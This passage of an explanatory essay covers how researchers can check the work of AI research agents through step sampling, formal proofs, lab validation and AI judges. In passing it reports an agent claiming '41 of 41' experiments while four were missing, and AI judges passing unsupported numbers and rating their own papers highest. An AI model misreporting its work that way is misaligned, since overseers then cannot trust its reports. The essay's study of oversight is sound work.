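Twenty correct steps are therefore weak evidence that a run is sound. Even if 14% of the steps were wrong, a sample of 20 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the researcher recognises every error she sees. If she notices only half of them, her chance of finding at least one error in 20 steps falls from 64% to 40%.

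Sampling works worst when one error matters far more than the others. Suppose the merge that lost one clinic's 30 patients is the third of 200 steps. A random sample of 20 steps has only a 10% chance of including it. The later steps may look correct, because each applies a valid calculation to the incomplete data. A sample also can't reveal steps the agent never took, such as the four missing experiments behind the "41 of 41" report.

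The researcher should therefore always check the steps that everything else depends on, such as merging data and excluding participants, and compare the finished work with the original plan. Random checks are more useful for repetitive work, such as extracting measurements from papers, where one wrong value rarely affects the others.

### Where checking is quick and where it is slow

The table lists four kinds of result, roughly from the quickest to check to the slowest.

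| Result | How to check it | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| A formal mathematical proof | A computer verifies every step | Making sure the formal statement is the intended theorem |
| A new version of existing scientific software | Compare its output with the established program's | Choosing good test cases and explaining differences |
| A statistical analysis | Read the code, trace the numbers, analyse the data again | Expert attention |
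| A predicted protein function | Make the protein and test it | Laboratory work |

An agent can write a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step follows from the ones before. This check adds little delay, however long the proof is. Mathematicians still have to understand the result, and Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them, according to the company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026).

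Some scientific software is nearly as easy to check. Digital Watch's *Anthropic outlines AI agent workflows for scientific computing* describes how an Anthropic researcher had Claude write a program that models the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmologists already have trusted programs for this, so an agent can compare its results with those programs' results as it works, but a program that does something new has no such reference.

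In biology, an agent can take minutes to propose an answer that takes months to test. Google DeepMind calls this the validation bottleneck. It gives the example of Gary Peltz at Stanford, who was looking for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He chose two candidates, and its Co-Scientist agent chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped and two of the agent's blocked the scarring, but only the tests could show which ones worked.

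More hypotheses don't lead to more discoveries if a laboratory is already testing as many as it can. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year, and one in ten is right. If an agent increases the number proposed from 20 to 200, the laboratory still confirms about one a year. If the agent also helps it choose better, so that three in ten of those it tests are right, it confirms about three. Some laboratories may already be at their limit. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

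Google DeepMind, which develops research agents itself, recommends opening up existing experimental facilities and investing in automated laboratories. It acknowledges that automated laboratories are expensive and suit only some fields, and that cells still need time to grow. Automated experiments also need checking. *Autonomous Research Agents* gives the example of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that was reported to have made dozens of new inorganic compounds. Other researchers later questioned how it had identified them.

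### Can AI do the checking too?

AI can read far more of an agent's work than a person can. The agents in Lee and colleagues' study took about 14 hours per paper on average, while the AI judge took about 28 minutes to evaluate one. A scientist might need days to inspect the same code and logs. In Queen and colleagues' test, AI auditors with well-organised logs found nearly all the altered claims, and newer models are likely to do better. On this view, researchers can leave most of the checking to AI and spend their time on the questions it flags.

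One objection is that the researcher then has to trust the checker instead of the agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether the numbers in agents' papers had proper support, and it accepted 19 of the 53 that lacked it (36%). A simple program that compared the words around each number with the labels in the agent's files accepted only seven of the 53 (13%). But the program could certify less than a quarter of all the numbers, and most of those it could not certify were fine. The two worked best together. Of the 52 numbers that both accepted in a set not used to tune the program, 51 were correct.

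Different AI judges can also reach different verdicts. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the agents' papers, it passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed six. Each judge was highly consistent with itself, so running either one repeatedly would not reveal the disagreement. GPT-6 Astra also gave its own papers the best marks. This does not seem to be simple favouritism, because the Claude judge also found the papers by OpenAI's models the cleanest.

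Testing a checker is easier than reading everything it checks. A researcher can plant 20 errors in an old analysis she knows well, then count how many the checker finds and how many false alarms it raises. An afternoon of testing could save weeks of reading, although planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. She would need to repeat the test when the model changes or the work moves to a new kind of data.

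The scientist also remains responsible for the result. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that scientists must oversee their agents, disclose what the agents contributed and answer questions about the work, because an agent cannot be morally responsible for it. Mo adds that agents face no consequences for unreliable answers. A scientist could meet these duties without reading every line of code if she approved the main decisions, kept the logs and knew how often her checker fails. If she had read only the finished paper, she would struggle to answer questions about how the agent chose its data.
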